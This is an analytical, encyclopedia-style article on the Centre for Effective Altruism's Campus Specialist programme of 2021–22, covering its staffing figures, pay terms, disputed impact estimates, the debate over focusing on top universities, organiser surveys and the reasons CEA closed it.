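# The Centre for Effective Altruism's Campus Specialist Programme

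## What the programme was and what the job offered

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways to help others and act on them, often by changing career. Its usual causes are global poverty, factory farming and risks to humanity's survival. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences and an online forum for the movement and supports hundreds of local groups, many of them student societies. A typical student group runs an introductory reading course of about eight weeks, holds talks, and puts interested members in touch with people who work on these causes.

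The Campus Specialist programme was CEA's scheme for staffing university effective altruism (EA) groups with full-time employees. CEA started it in autumn 2021, pitched it mainly to students and recent graduates, and ended it in 2022. Each specialist was to build up the EA group at one of the 17 "focus universities" that CEA had picked for extra support.

### The grants it replaced

Student organisers were volunteers until 2018, when the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began to pay some of them through Community Building Grants, which were also open to city and national groups. By late 2021 CEA had concluded that the grants served university organisers badly. It listed what had gone wrong and apologised for it in *A huge opportunity for impact*, the EA Forum post that launched the new programme.

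Each grant lasted a year, so organisers could not plan far ahead for their groups or their careers. CEA wrote that some grantees feared losing both their income and a meaningful career if they fell short of "certain opaque standards", and that the instability had affected them badly. Some grants covered only part of the week, and these grantees also took other jobs. Grantees were not CEA staff, had no obvious next step when their grants ended, and found the role hard to explain to people outside the movement. CEA also faulted its own management for having no clear strategy for what university groups should achieve and no system for sharing good ideas between groups. Its staff had some conversations with grantees but gave them no ongoing support.

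One would expect an organisation to criticise its old scheme in a launch post, since the old scheme's faults are arguments for the new one. But CEA also acknowledged the lack of support in *Mistakes we've made*, a public list of its errors written for another purpose. It said that many grantees had expected coaching or professional development that it lacked the staff to give, partly because of its own optimistic statements. In the programme's first two years, CEA also gave out substantially less money than it had publicly forecast. In July 2020 it announced that applications would reopen "around January 2021", but it later decided to delay this and didn't update group leaders on the timetable until March 2021. The list doesn't mention insecure income or opaque standards, so the evidence for those two faults is the launch post.

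City and national groups kept the grants. Only at the focus universities did the Campus Specialist programme take their place.

### The focus universities and their staff in autumn 2021

CEA chose the focus universities mainly by how much influence it expected an average graduate to have, according to its quarterly report of 5 November, *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400%* (2021). To estimate this, staff looked at university rankings and at what alumni had done, counting the politicians, very wealthy people and prize winners among them. CEA also gave some weight to the existing student group's track record and the quality of its leaders. It added Brown in the third quarter of 2021 because the group there had done well for a long time. Thirteen of the 17 universities were in the United States, three were in England and one was in Hong Kong. Readers of the launch post soon disputed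 both the concentration on top universities and the choice of countries.

Thirteen of the 17 groups had money for at least one part-time or full-time organiser in the 2021–22 school year, up from six the year before. CEA had approved 24 new grants at these universities, all but one of them for part-time work. Together they came to 7.4 full-time equivalents (FTE), counting two half-time organisers as one, so the average grant paid for about a day and a half of work a week. The full-time grant went to Cambridge. At Columbia, four people shared three-quarters of a full-time post.

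The 7.4 FTE covered new grants only. CEA staff were asked for the full figures and, in mid-November, posted a count for each university in a comment on the forum copy of the Centre for Effective Altruism's report, *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400%*. The table shows both counts.

| University | New grants (FTE) | People on new grants | All staffing, mid-November (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
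| Cambridge | 1.0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Oxford | none | none | 2.0 |
| Berkeley | 0.9 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Yale | 0.45 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Harvard | 0.875 | 3 | 1.375 |
| Stanford | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| MIT | 0.875 | 3 | 1.125 |
| Columbia | 0.75 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 |
| London School of Economics | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Swarthmore | 0.75 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Brown | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Georgetown | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
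| Chicago | none | none | 0.15 |
| Caltech | none | none | 0 |
| Hong Kong | none | none | 0 |
| Princeton | none | none | 0 |
| Total | 7.4 | 24 | 17.1 |

The groups averaged about one full-time organiser per university, but the posts were very unevenly spread, with a fifth of the total at Cambridge. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a separate grant-maker, rather than CEA, paid for one of Berkeley's 1.9 posts. CEA thought that any of these groups could take on at least two full-time people. Only Cambridge and Oxford had that many, and bringing the other 15 up to two each would have taken roughly 18 more full-time staff.

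CEA had spent the summer of 2021 trying to find such people. It paid potential organisers to spend eight weeks learning about community building and planning for their groups, and it held retreats for group leaders in the United States and Britain. Its staff roughly estimated that such a summer programme might yield one extra FTE of organising for about 200 hours of their own time, but said they were quite unsure of the figure. The summer mostly produced part-time organisers. CEA expected the part-time roles to lead to full-time work as Campus Specialists.

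### What a specialist was meant to build

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) measured its success in "highly engaged EAs". *CEA grew a lot in the past year* (2021) defines them as people who are motivated in part by an impartial care for others, think very carefully about how best to help them, and take significant action to do so, most likely through their careers. "Impartial" means without regard to nationality, date of birth or species, except where those are morally relevant. CEA said that it set a high bar for each of these criteria. To decide whether someone met them, staff interviewed the person or looked for other strong evidence, such as a job at a demanding organisation with close ties to the movement.

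In the comments under CEA's launch post, one of the Campus Specialist programme's managers defined a highly engaged EA somewhat differently, as someone who has a good understanding of EA principles, reasons well, and takes significant actions, "like career plans", based on those principles. This wording leaves out the motive and allows a plan to count as an action. Including plans makes a real difference with undergraduates, because few of them will have started a career when they are counted.

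Specialists were to produce such people at "Campus Centres", CEA's name for mature university groups with dozens of engaged students, office space and a team of full-time staff. A centre would introduce students to EA, run programmes on particular causes, give career advice, and bring in professionals for talks. CEA wanted at least a dozen centres by 2024, each helping eight or more people a year into careers on the problems CEA considered most important. It wanted the centres to differ from one another. One might run a course for future development economists, another might run a bootcamp in machine learning and AI safety, and a third might open a selective workspace where students could start projects.

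CEA said a few groups were already part of the way there. One held the equivalent of a small conference every week of term, with shared working time, seminars, a talk and a social, and regularly drew around 70 people. One group planned to spend about $1 million a year, partly on online programmes open to people elsewhere.

CEA used Stanford as its example of what happens without permanent staff. In 2015 the Stanford group included several people who later became prominent in the movement. After they graduated and moved away, the group had only one active member for a few years. It still held some events, but by CEA's account nobody new became deeply involved. Student societies lose their leaders every few years, and an obvious remedy is to employ someone who stays through several cohorts. How well this would work depended on how long the employee stayed, and CEA's terms on that were looser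 than the word "centre" might suggest.

### The work and the person CEA wanted

The terms of the job come from the launch post and the job description, *Campus Specialist*, both of which CEA wrote to attract applicants. They are good evidence of what CEA intended and what it offered to pay, but poor evidence of what the work was like. The closest either document comes to such evidence is an unattributed remark that people already in the role enjoyed it.

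A specialist would first work out which activities were best at creating highly engaged EAs, then write a strategic plan for the university on that basis. Most of the rest of the job was directing a team of student interns and volunteers, recruiting more of them, studying how students responded to existing programmes, and trying out new ones. CEA had complained that the old grants gave good ideas no way to spread between campuses, so specialists would send it data and compare results with their counterparts elsewhere. Specialists had a good deal of freedom over content, and could drop the general EA group altogether to work only on existential risk, animal welfare or global health.

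CEA did not list a required degree or minimum experience. It asked for people who followed EA research, could explain the main causes and the different worldviews behind them, took feedback well, and had a record of getting others excited about ideas. In the launch post, it also asked for people eager to start ambitious projects, and said that each of these traits was fairly common but the combination was rare.

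The launch post and the job description differ on how much it helped to know the university already. In the launch post, CEA told recent graduates that they could be experts in their early twenties if they went back to their own campus, because they would know its culture, its sympathetic professors and how to pitch EA to draw a large audience. In the job description, it told applicants that they need not have attended a focus university, since current students would supply the local knowledge. Both can be true, but graduates' knowledge of their own campus was a large part of the case for hiring people so young.

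Applicants went through one or more trial tasks, interviews and a reference check, and the best of them also did a work trial on site. CEA would sponsor visas where it could. It wanted most recruits to start by June 2022, in time for a summer induction.

### Pay, time and the two-year promise

A specialist with no work experience would start on $66,900 to $80,000 in the United States, depending on location, or £42,200 to £46,300 in Britain. The job also came with health insurance, 25 days of paid holiday, and £2,000 a year for training or coaching. CEA promised a dedicated adviser, flights to EA conferences, and desk space in its Oxford offices. In 2022, specialists would also have guaranteed access to advisers at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement.

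Specialists could also spend up to 30% of their working hours on other things, such as research, applying to graduate school, a trial at another organisation or a start-up of their own. Over two years, the full allowance comes to about seven months. A specialist who used all of it would have worked 0.7 FTE for the campus, which is less than "full-time organiser" implies but more than twice the time funded by the average grant that autumn.

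CEA committed to employ each specialist for two years, while the specialist committed to stay for one academic year. If CEA dismissed someone early for poor performance, it would pay six months' salary, which was $33,450 or £21,100 at the bottom of the starting ranges. The arrangement shifted most of the risk onto CEA and addressed the worst complaint about the old grants, that organisers depended on funding from one year to the next. It also meant that a centre could lose its founder after about nine months, which fits poorly with the lesson CEA drew from Stanford.

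The documents do less to address the other half of the old complaint, which was about opaque standards. Neither one defines underperformance. The benchmark of eight people a year was public, but CEA did not say whether a specialist who missed it would face consequences. The terms also do not cover what would happen to the two-year promise if CEA closed the programme.

CEA said that specialists who did well could be promoted to Campus Director, with higher pay, a full-time staff to hire and manage, and more say over the centre's goals. Others might oversee several campuses, or start a project with their managers' endorsement to the movement's funders. As evidence that organising could lead to other jobs, CEA pointed to former full-time organisers who had gone on to manage research at GovAI, an AI governance institute, or to work on operations at Forethought, another research organisation.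 Those people had been organisers under earlier arrangements, so their careers are examples of what organisers could do next but provide little evidence about the new job.

Students who had not yet graduated could become Campus Specialist Interns. The internship was paid and carried many of the same benefits as the specialist job. Interns could work part-time during their degree, or up to full-time during a vacation or a semester off. They would help their university's specialist if it had one, and otherwise they were the paid staff there.

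### When it began, and how many people it hired

In its closure post, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) dated the programme's launch to "the fall", meaning autumn 2021. The work began about then, and public recruitment followed some weeks later. Between July and September 2021, CEA gave two members of its groups team, Will Payne and Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the title of Campus Specialist Manager. By mid-November, its staff were encouraging forum readers to apply to the programme by name. The launch post was up by 17 December 2021, the date of one of its comments, and the job description appeared a little later. The weekly management calls that CEA said it tried out "in the fall" were therefore probably with organisers it already funded. Publicly recruited staff could hardly have started by then, because CEA put the hiring process at six months.

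The closure post is harder to date. On 7 April 2022, *CEA Groups Q4 '21 & Q1 '22 update* (Rothman and Gledhill, 2022) promised a separate report on the focus universities, and CEA referred readers of the closure post back to that update. CEA therefore announced the closure on or after 7 April. It later gave 2022 as the year the programme ended, so nobody hired through the public drive can have completed two years in it.

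It is unknown how many specialists CEA hired, or for which universities. CEA gave no figure in the launch post or the closure post. Rothman and Gledhill listed new staff for city and national groups by place, down to 0.5 FTE in Germany, but left the focus universities for the later report. CEA referred in the launch post to people "currently working" as specialists, but a CEA manager wrote in the comments that most focus universities did not yet have one, so eight or fewer campuses had a specialist at the time. The only hiring result CEA gave in the closure post was its belief that at least ten new part-time organisers were working at top universities who would not have been there without it.

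## The estimates of impact and the objections to them

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) offered specialists generous terms because it expected a good specialist to create tens of millions of dollars of value a year. In the launch post, it supported this with another organisation's survey, remarks from two well-known people in the movement, and a calculation in a footnote. Most commenters welcomed the programme, but several questioned the money and the choice of universities.

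### The survey of 217 people

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA projects now called Coefficient Giving, ran the survey in autumn 2020. It questioned people who did or were interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the far future, chiefly by reducing risks such as those from advanced AI and pandemics. Advisers in these fields recommended people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good, mostly people they had first noticed or come to think more highly of since mid-2017. Open Philanthropy offered 242 people $200 each to fill in a form that took around three hours, and 217 did. So few people declined that non-response can't have distorted the results much. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger worry, because the advisers recommended people they knew, and some advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about.

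CEA pointed out that respondents had, on average, first heard of EA or related ideas when they were of college age. Open Philanthropy found a median age of 20 and a mean of about 21, although 27% had heard by 18. These figures don't show that student groups reached them. Respondents were most commonly introduced by a friend or another personal contact, and many came across a book or a website on their own. They also thought, on average, that the best age for them to hear would have been 16, which is an argument for working in schools.

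CEA reported that groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of the impact of all EA groups. Open Philanthropy measured this impact by scoring respondents' own reports of what had influenced them. An influence earned 1 point if it had slightly helped a respondent to do good, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and lost the same amounts for hindering. Another version weighted each respondent's points by the advisers' guess at the value of that person's career. Respondents mentioned 66 groups, and those at the four universities received 44% of the groups' points without weights and 53% with them.

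That is a share of the credit given to groups, which was itself fairly small. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that groups and online forums, which were among the 34 influences on the survey's list, together received 10–20% of the reported impact. The four universities' groups therefore received very roughly 4–11% of the total, and less if the forums are excluded. But when respondents were asked, without a list in front of them, for the few things that had helped them most, they named EA groups more often than any other item on the survey's list. Groups clearly mattered to many of these people, but estimates of how much they mattered depend on how the question is asked.

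The four universities would have scored well in this sample even if their groups had been ordinary. Rose (2021) reported in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* that 44% of respondents had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 15 universities, against about 15% in a broader survey of the movement. The four groups had also had more time to help people, because they were older than many of the other groups, some of which started in 2016 or later.

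### Why the survey could not show what a new organiser would add

Measuring what a paid organiser adds would require comparing similar campuses with and without one, or at least following everyone who came to a group's events. Open Philanthropy surveyed people who had stayed and done well, and the advisers had no reason to recommend a student whom a group had put off. Rose acknowledged that the data were mainly about "success stories", with very little on people who started down the same path and left it.

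Respondents had to judge how far each influence had moved them beyond what they would have expected of people with similar abilities and backgrounds, which is hard to do from memory. In a sample of 50 that Rose checked closely, about a fifth contradicted themselves by leaving an influence out of their most important factors and later ranking it above one they had included. A fair number had founded or run the groups they credited, and some said that running the group was what drew them in. If a salaried graduate takes over that work, students might have less of it to do.

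Another problem is that the survey is mostly evidence about volunteer organisers. Rose thought that most of the impact it recorded fell between 2015 and 2018, and CEA only began paying organisers in 2018.

About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, against 8% at each of Oxford and Cambridge, which have well over twice as many undergraduates. MIT therefore produced about twice as many respondents per undergraduate. Yet its EA group received so little credit that Rose named MIT as a place where a group might do much more. A strong group might have found many more such people there, but the data are also consistent with people of this kind finding their way to the work without a group, in which case an organiser would add little.

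The launch post included endorsements from two people who had seen a lot of organisers' work. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making in this area, called top universities possibly the best setting for EA recruitment anywhere. Buck Shlegeris, a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, wrote that a capable student at a suitable university with fewer than two full-time organisers should probably spend the equivalent of a full-time year organising. These endorsements are not conclusive, because Zabel also managed the survey project, so hers is not independent of the survey, and both had belonged to the Stanford group that CEA held up as an example.

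### The $80 million calculation

CEA assumed that the best specialists would help create about ten highly engaged people a year, each of whom would produce $2 million of additional value a year for 40 years. It discounted future value at 20% a year and valued each year of a specialist's work at about $80 million. The $2 million came from a rough estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that someone in one of the most impactful roles creates "millions of dollars" of value a year.

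The standard formula for the present value of a fixed annual sum is A × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r, where A is the sum, r the discount rate and n the number of years. With CEA's inputs, it gives almost exactly $10 million per person, or $100 million for ten. If the value starts a year later, the total falls to $83 million. CEA did not show its calculation, but multiplying by 0.8 for each year that passes, instead of dividing by 1.2, gives $80 million. The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

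At a 20% discount rate, halving the career to 20 years reduces the total by less than 3%, but a five-year delay cuts it to $40 million. A first-year student may need three or four years to graduate and longer to reach a senior job. CEA mentioned "some delay" but did not put a number on it.

The annual value per person matters most. 80,000 Hours' 2021 article *Is effective altruism growing* valued the labour of the movement's active members at $50,000 to $500,000 a year each, with about 20 years of work remaining after allowing for people who drop out. These are averages across some 7,400 people, and 80,000 Hours noted that a few outliers accounted for much of the value. The averages are compatible with an estimate of $2 million for someone in an exceptional role, but CEA's calculation requires all ten of a specialist's recruits to be exceptional, every year.

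CEA also said that its figure did not account for what would have happened without the specialist, and that adjusting for people who would have found EA anyway would reduce the impact "several-fold". It did not give a more precise number, so the last column of the table divides by four purely as an illustration.

| Assumptions | Value of ten people | Divided by four |
|---|---|---|
| CEA's published figure | $80 million | $20 million |
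| CEA's inputs, standard formula | $100 million | $25 million |
| The same, starting one year later | $83 million | $21 million |
| The same, starting five years later | $40 million | $10 million |
| 80,000 Hours' range for active members, 20 years, discounted at 20% | $2.4–24 million | $0.6–6 million |

Zabel's advice allows a rough check on the $20 million figure. Zabel generally recommended that strong community-builders do that work rather than earn money to donate, even if they could give more than $500,000 a year. That amount is a minimum, but it is one fortieth of $20 million.

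Four community builders later examined the launch post's argument in *We need more discussion and clarity on how university groups ...*, written for an exercise in criticising the movement's ideas. They had planned to write only about the dollar estimates, but found too little reasoning behind them to fill a post. They argued that mentors, internships and the rest of the movement deserve part of the credit for anyone's career, and that an organiser who displaces a better one could have a negative effect, a risk CEA had itself told applicants to consider. They still thought university groups worth funding even if the true value was a small fraction of the estimates. That seems right for a specialist paid $80,000, provided that the specialist does add ten people, since even the lowest figure in the table is several times that salary.

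After the programme ended, Birnbaum (2025) quoted the $80 million figure in *Why You Should Become a University Group Organizer* to encourage students to run groups. Birnbaum also quoted CEA's warning about counterfactuals.

### A dozen centres, eight people each

In a footnote just before the calculation, CEA wrote that top campuses already created around 8 to 10 such people a year, again without adjusting for counterfactuals. At eight people each, the dozen Campus Centres it wanted by 2024 would help at least 96 people a year. Each campus's target was no higher than what CEA thought its best groups had already reached, largely with volunteers and part-time staff. Bringing a dozen universities up to that level in three years was the ambitious part, but CEA called it "very plausible" because a few groups were already on track.

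These numbers weaken the $80 million estimate. If a group already produces nine people a year and a specialist raises that to ten, the specialist has added one person, worth $8 million on CEA's figures. At a university like Princeton or Caltech, which had no funded organiser in late 2021, nearly all of the eight might be new. On CEA's figures, a specialist was therefore worth most where the group was weakest, but CEA gave some weight to a strong track record when choosing focus universities.

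It's also unclear what CEA meant to count. The launch post's target was people beginning a career, but in the comments a programme manager gave the benchmark as eight people becoming highly engaged, which could mean little more than having a serious career plan. The four community builders thought this distinction crucial. They argued that a group finds engaged people by selecting for agreement with EA, but that valuable work also takes competence, which a student society is poorly placed to judge or provide. They imagined a student who joins everything, starts a research project on alternative proteins, and then leaves for a gap year and a graduate job outside the movement. Her group could count her as a success years before anyone knew whether her career would be worth $2 million a year.

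One commenter suggested comparing results with the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat and runs student groups. CEA's manager agreed that benchmarks were important but thought the two organisations' goals were too different to compare results directly.

Nobody tested the forecast, because CEA closed the programme in 2022. It described the closure as a change in who would fund organisers, "not a signal about impact". In October 2024, Joris, McCurdy and Dial set nearly the same goal in *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*: at least ten groups at top universities, each with eight or more highly engaged people per graduating class, by June 2027. Their models were the Stanford group in 2020 and the Cambridge group in 2021. The new goal suggests that fewer than a dozen groups were working at that level in 2024.

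### How much to spend on one campus

CEA told applicants that they could be managing "a multi-million dollar budget" within three years. A commenter from One for the World, a charity that asks students and graduates to pledge part of their income, calculated that this might mean $17 million to $54 million a year across the 17 focus universities, or about $1 million to $3 million each. The commenter supported the programme but pointed out that it had no track record or tested method, and that with so much money it could dominate a campus even if it was less effective than the alternatives. The commenter was particularly concerned about smaller groups with other aims if most of the money went to longtermist work, which already had far more EA funding.

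Another reader asked whether spending millions on one campus could really do more good than building communities in ten countries, and CEA replied with its own figures. Its manager was "pretty confident" that CEA would fund a specialist who had a good use for $3 million a year in 2025, and thought a specialist would probably have one. The money might pay for a team of ten, fellowships, large retreats, a shared workspace, summer research posts or grants for students' projects. The $54 million was therefore what CEA would spend if good enough plans came along, rather than a budget.

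The manager also rejected the comparison with ten countries, since CEA already supported groups in at least that many. The manager thought it better to ask whether the money would do more good on a campus than in the least valuable use the movement would otherwise find for it, after allowing for investment returns. That test was easy to pass in 2021, when 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to EA causes and were giving away around 1% of it a year. Much of the recent growth in that sum came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. 80,000 Hours warned that the exchange's value could easily fall by 80%, and it went bankrupt in November 2022.

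Justifying a $3 million budget takes much stronger assumptions than justifying a salary. If ten people are worth $20 million after the adjustment for counterfactuals, that is more than six times the budget. At the bottom of 80,000 Hours' range, they are worth $0.6 million, a fifth of the budget. A bigger team might recruit more than ten people, but there was no evidence yet on how recruitment would rise with spending. The reply also did not address the One for the World commenter's worry about other campus groups.

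### The argument over top universities

A German reader doubted that a group at a top university was clearly more valuable than one at a mediocre university. The reader wrote that universities in Germany differ less, and that a department can be much better or worse than its university as a whole. Another commenter replied that American universities are highly stratified, and estimated that average admission-test scores at the best universities are about a standard deviation above those at the fiftieth-ranked. The commenter added that the best universities' prestige attracts ambitious students even in subjects that other universities teach better.

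A commenter who had studied at both Penn State and Princeton then noted that about a third of American Nobel laureates took their first degree outside the world's top 100 universities. The reply was that the other two-thirds came from just 100 of some 30,000 institutions, so if outreach can only cover a few campuses, it should go where talented people are most concentrated.

But that count is per institution, and many elite institutions are small. The Penn State commenter said its honours college had test scores similar to Princeton's and about half as many students, which made it larger than Swarthmore, one of CEA's focus universities. Large state universities such as Illinois or Texas might have as many potential recruits as Princeton, though with less wealth and fewer political connections. An organiser would have to find them among tens of thousands of other students, but honours colleges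 offer a ready-made filter. Another reader added that students there might be easier to interest, because banks, consultancies and famous professors compete less for their attention.

One reader also objected that a French or German student had to clear a higher bar than a British or American one to reach a campus that CEA supported heavily, because going abroad to university is harder than studying at home. The list had no university in Canada, Australia, Singapore or continental Europe. The same reader suspected that world rankings favour English-speaking countries, but largely withdrew that point after looking at the Shanghai ranking again. Others replied that Australia and Germany have no real equivalent of Harvard, so their best students are scattered and harder to reach through any one campus. A former organiser with around five years of experience made a similar point in a 2025 comment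 on Birnbaum's post, saying that groups in mainland Europe were often so small that meetings felt awkward and preparing talks seemed a poor use of time.

CEA replied that it had not relied on rankings alone. The focus universities received about half of its groups team's attention and less than half of its grant money, and other universities had a lighter support programme. Staff were comparing how many highly engaged people each programme produced per full-time employee, and would use the result to decide whether to add more focus universities. The comparison would also show whether finding talented people at other universities took more staff time. CEA thought the question made little difference in the short term, because most focus universities still had no specialist.

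In 2024 the head of CEA's university team, who posts as Joris, conceded much of the critics' point in a personal comment on the pilot announcement. Joris wrote that most of the talented people the movement would want "are just not at these few institutions". Joris still favoured putting some extra effort into top universities, because people in certain positions have far more power to change the world and because support for other groups was by then well established. The pilot had taken about 20% of the team's time since May, while broad support had taken at least 30%.

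How often top universities lead to such positions depends on the position. Education Next's *The Surprising Role of Public Universities in Forging America's Leaders* examined governors, state legislative leaders, state supreme court justices and other state officials, along with leading lawyers in each state. These leaders were more likely to have attended a flagship public university than one of the 12 "Ivy-plus" universities (the Ivy League, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). Among legislative leaders the ratio was seven to one. The 49 governors with degrees had graduated from 46 different colleges.

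The Education Next article contrasts this with a 2024 study by Jonathan Wai and colleagues, who found that a few elite universities produced a large share of presidents, senators, Nobel laureates and heads of the largest companies. In 2023, Raj Chetty's team found that attending an Ivy-plus university itself raises a student's chances of reaching an elite position. The article attributes the difference mainly to definitions and argues that the other researchers picked fields where elite graduates already select one another.

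The alumni records that CEA had used to choose its campuses are closer to Wai's list. CEA's choice of campuses was reasonable for a movement that wants people in national government or leading research laboratories. The case for that choice is weaker for state policy and has little bearing on other countries. None of this research measured how many students on a campus would be interested in EA.

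### Short AI timelines

When a reader asked about the downsides of the job, CEA said in its reply that people who expected the next five to ten years to be pivotal, for instance because they expected advanced AI by then, might conclude that outreach to students would have an effect too late. CEA thought the job could still be a good choice for someone whose timeline was 15 to 20 years.

By its own calculation, ten recruits who need five years to reach valuable work are worth about $40 million over a full career, before any adjustment for counterfactuals. If nothing they do after year ten counts, they are worth about $24 million. If the cut-off comes at year five, they are worth nothing. CEA did not explain its 20% discount rate, which may already have included some allowance for an early cut-off.

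Birnbaum was still answering the same objection in 2025. He replied that AI does not make other causes irrelevant, and that AI safety itself needs people who hold EA principles, because people drawn to the field by status or interesting problems may do work that doesn't help.

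## What CEA measured and why it closed the programme

On 13 April 2022, about four months after the programme's launch post, CEA announced that it was closing the Campus Specialist programme and its associated internships. The head of CEA's groups team explained the decision in the closure post, which also gave a few counts of the team's work and the results of two small surveys of organisers. The post gave no figures for the students whom specialists had helped.

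### Calls, applications and retreats

In roughly the second half of 2021, CEA's focus-university team assessed more than 50 funding applications, answered 200 requests for calls and had 125 attendees at its retreats. These figures cover all the team's work for focus universities, including its work with organisers on the older grants, so they are very weak evidence about the Campus Specialists. The team was busy, though, as the four members named in the closure post were handling about eight calls a week on top of the applications and retreats.

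The only count that comes close to a result is the ten or more part-time organisers whom CEA credited to its own efforts. The claim was fairly modest, since CEA had approved grants for 24 people by the end of September. CEA also acknowledged in its autumn report that others, including a separate Student Careers Team, had encouraged people to apply. But the closure post doesn't explain how CEA arrived at ten. At the average size of that autumn's part-time grants, ten organisers would equal a little under three full-time posts, compared with the roughly 18 that CEA still needed.

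CEA had planned a more useful measure, the number of people that group programmes had helped to become highly engaged. In November 2021 it said it was working with group leaders to find this number for the previous two school years, which would have given it a baseline for its target of eight people a year per campus. CEA didn't report a result in its closure post, but it did write that a new metric for groups takes at least a semester to test. It closed the programme before the end of the programme's second semester.

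### The two January surveys

In January 2022 CEA asked some of the full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate, from 1 to 7, how useful they had found various kinds of support. CEA had provided thirteen of these, such as its calls and its British and American retreats. Another eight came from other people and organisations, including the Global Challenges Project, which supports student organisers; Lightcone, which had hosted a winter retreat; and individual grant-makers at Open Philanthropy and the EA Infrastructure Fund.

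CEA also surveyed people from earlier-stage groups who had come to its coordination summit that month. Both sets of organisers scored the outside support higher. The last row for each group in the table is inferred by dividing the total points by the average score.

| Organisers surveyed | Measure | CEA's support | Others' support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford | Average score out of 7 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
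| | Total points | 246 | 201 |
| | Implied number of ratings | about 59 | about 39 |
| Earlier-stage groups | Average score out of 7 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| | Total points | 297 | 345 |
| | Implied number of ratings | about 62 | about 64 |

CEA didn't say how many people answered, but the totals for the first survey show that at least five did. There were 59 ratings over 13 items, which is between four and five per item, and 39 ratings over eight items, which is just under five. Exactly five people would fit both totals if they marked a few items as not applicable, but there could have been more if many more items were left blank. CEA didn't publish the number of items in the second survey, so the same method gives the number of ratings but not the number of people.

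The survey had only five respondents, so if one organiser had scored every CEA item two points higher, CEA's average would have risen by about 0.4, nearly half the gap. But the three universities had only 6.8 FTE of paid organising in mid-November, so those five may well have been most of the people CEA could have asked. The survey is reasonable evidence of what paid organisers at those three universities thought, but weak evidence about organisers at the other 14 focus universities, nearly all of which had fewer staff.

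CEA let respondents answer anonymously, but anonymity gives little protection in a group of five, and some respondents may have relied on funding from the organisations they were rating. Everyone in the second survey had accepted an invitation to a CEA event, so they might be expected to favour CEA. That they still preferred the outside support makes the result somewhat more convincing.

CEA itself listed several problems with the survey results. It had divided its services more finely than other people's, which may have lowered the score for each one. More items also meant more points, so its higher total in the first survey wasn't evidence that it had helped more. Some of its retreats were meant to enthuse less involved organisers, but experienced organisers filled in the form. A low average could also be acceptable if each service was very useful to a few people and easy for everyone else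 to ignore. One reader asked for the wording of a sample question and how CEA had introduced the scale, neither of which is in the post.

In the body of the post, CEA said that organisers had rated its services about 85% as valuable as the "average service". It didn't show how it got this number. CEA's average was 82% of the outside average in the first survey and 89% in the second, so 85% looks like a rough midpoint. The percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1 and a 6 doesn't necessarily mean twice as much help as a 3.

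In their detailed answers, the experienced organisers said calls with CEA staff were less useful than calls with people elsewhere. They found retreats generally more useful and various forms of funding quite useful, though leaders valued quite different things. Organisers from earlier-stage groups preferred long or narrowly focused events, such as Lightcone's winter retreat and the residencies, to CEA's shorter retreats.

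### The reasons for closing

CEA said it closed the programme to narrow its focus. Its groups team was trying to serve new university groups, established groups at focus universities, and city and national groups, and their leaders needed different things. The closure was CEA's second attempt within a year to narrow its work. In May 2021 it had restricted its Community Building Grants to certain universities and cities, arguing that it had few staff and that a narrower programme would grow faster in the long run.

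*Red teaming CEA's community building work*, a long anonymous critique from 2022, traces the problem of overstretched staff through a series of earlier CEA projects. By late 2016 CEA had listed spreading its staff too thin among its more significant mistakes. In 2017 it admitted that it had tried several approaches to local groups but had not kept some of them going long enough to tell whether they worked. Closing the Campus Specialist programme after little more than half a year eased the strain on staff, but it also meant that CEA had again ended an approach too early to judge it.

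CEA had built the programme partly to meet group leaders' requests for more management and career stability, and demand for it was high. But the weekly remote management calls that CEA tried in the autumn also helped less than it had hoped, which fits the low opinion of its calls in the January survey. CEA had hardly begun to test its promise of at least two years' employment.

CEA also struggled to find the right people to lead the work. Some of its focus-university team wanted to do work that seemed to belong elsewhere, such as building the field of AI safety directly, starting projects on the ground at a campus, or matching students with mentors at conferences. The head of groups thought the best person to support advanced groups might be someone who had already run a very successful Campus Centre. Such people were "still emerging", because CEA had only recently created the job.

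CEA thought Open Philanthropy was better placed to fund these groups, especially if the aim was to turn some of them into substantial organisations, as had happened at Cambridge and Stanford. Open Philanthropy had experience of seeding organisations and encouraging people to be more ambitious, and it was launching two fellowships that would pay organisers. CEA's argument is plausible, but the surveys give it little support, because organisers had found funding useful and only CEA's calls had compared badly. Two of Open Philanthropy's staff also commented on a draft of the closure post, so the post isn't an independent assessment of who should fund the groups.

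The support that organisers had complained about was harder to hand over. CEA hoped that the Global Challenges Project, Lightcone and the Cambridge and Stanford groups would provide it. CEA wrote in its annual review at the end of 2022 that Open Philanthropy supplied only funding, and listed this as a downside of the transfer. CEA was then looking into whether it could again offer advice and retreats to top university groups.

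CEA's last reason was that it might be crowding others out. It worried that by trying to cover every kind of group it seemed to "own" the field, and said there was some evidence, which it didn't describe, that this had discouraged others from experimenting at focus universities that year. Its own survey listed eight kinds of outside support that organisers were already using, so any crowding out was far from complete. The red-teaming critique also raised concerns about the movement's reliance on CEA, but argued that several organisations should work in the same area so that one failure would do less damage. On that view, CEA could have stayed and welcomed competitors.

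### The programmes CEA kept

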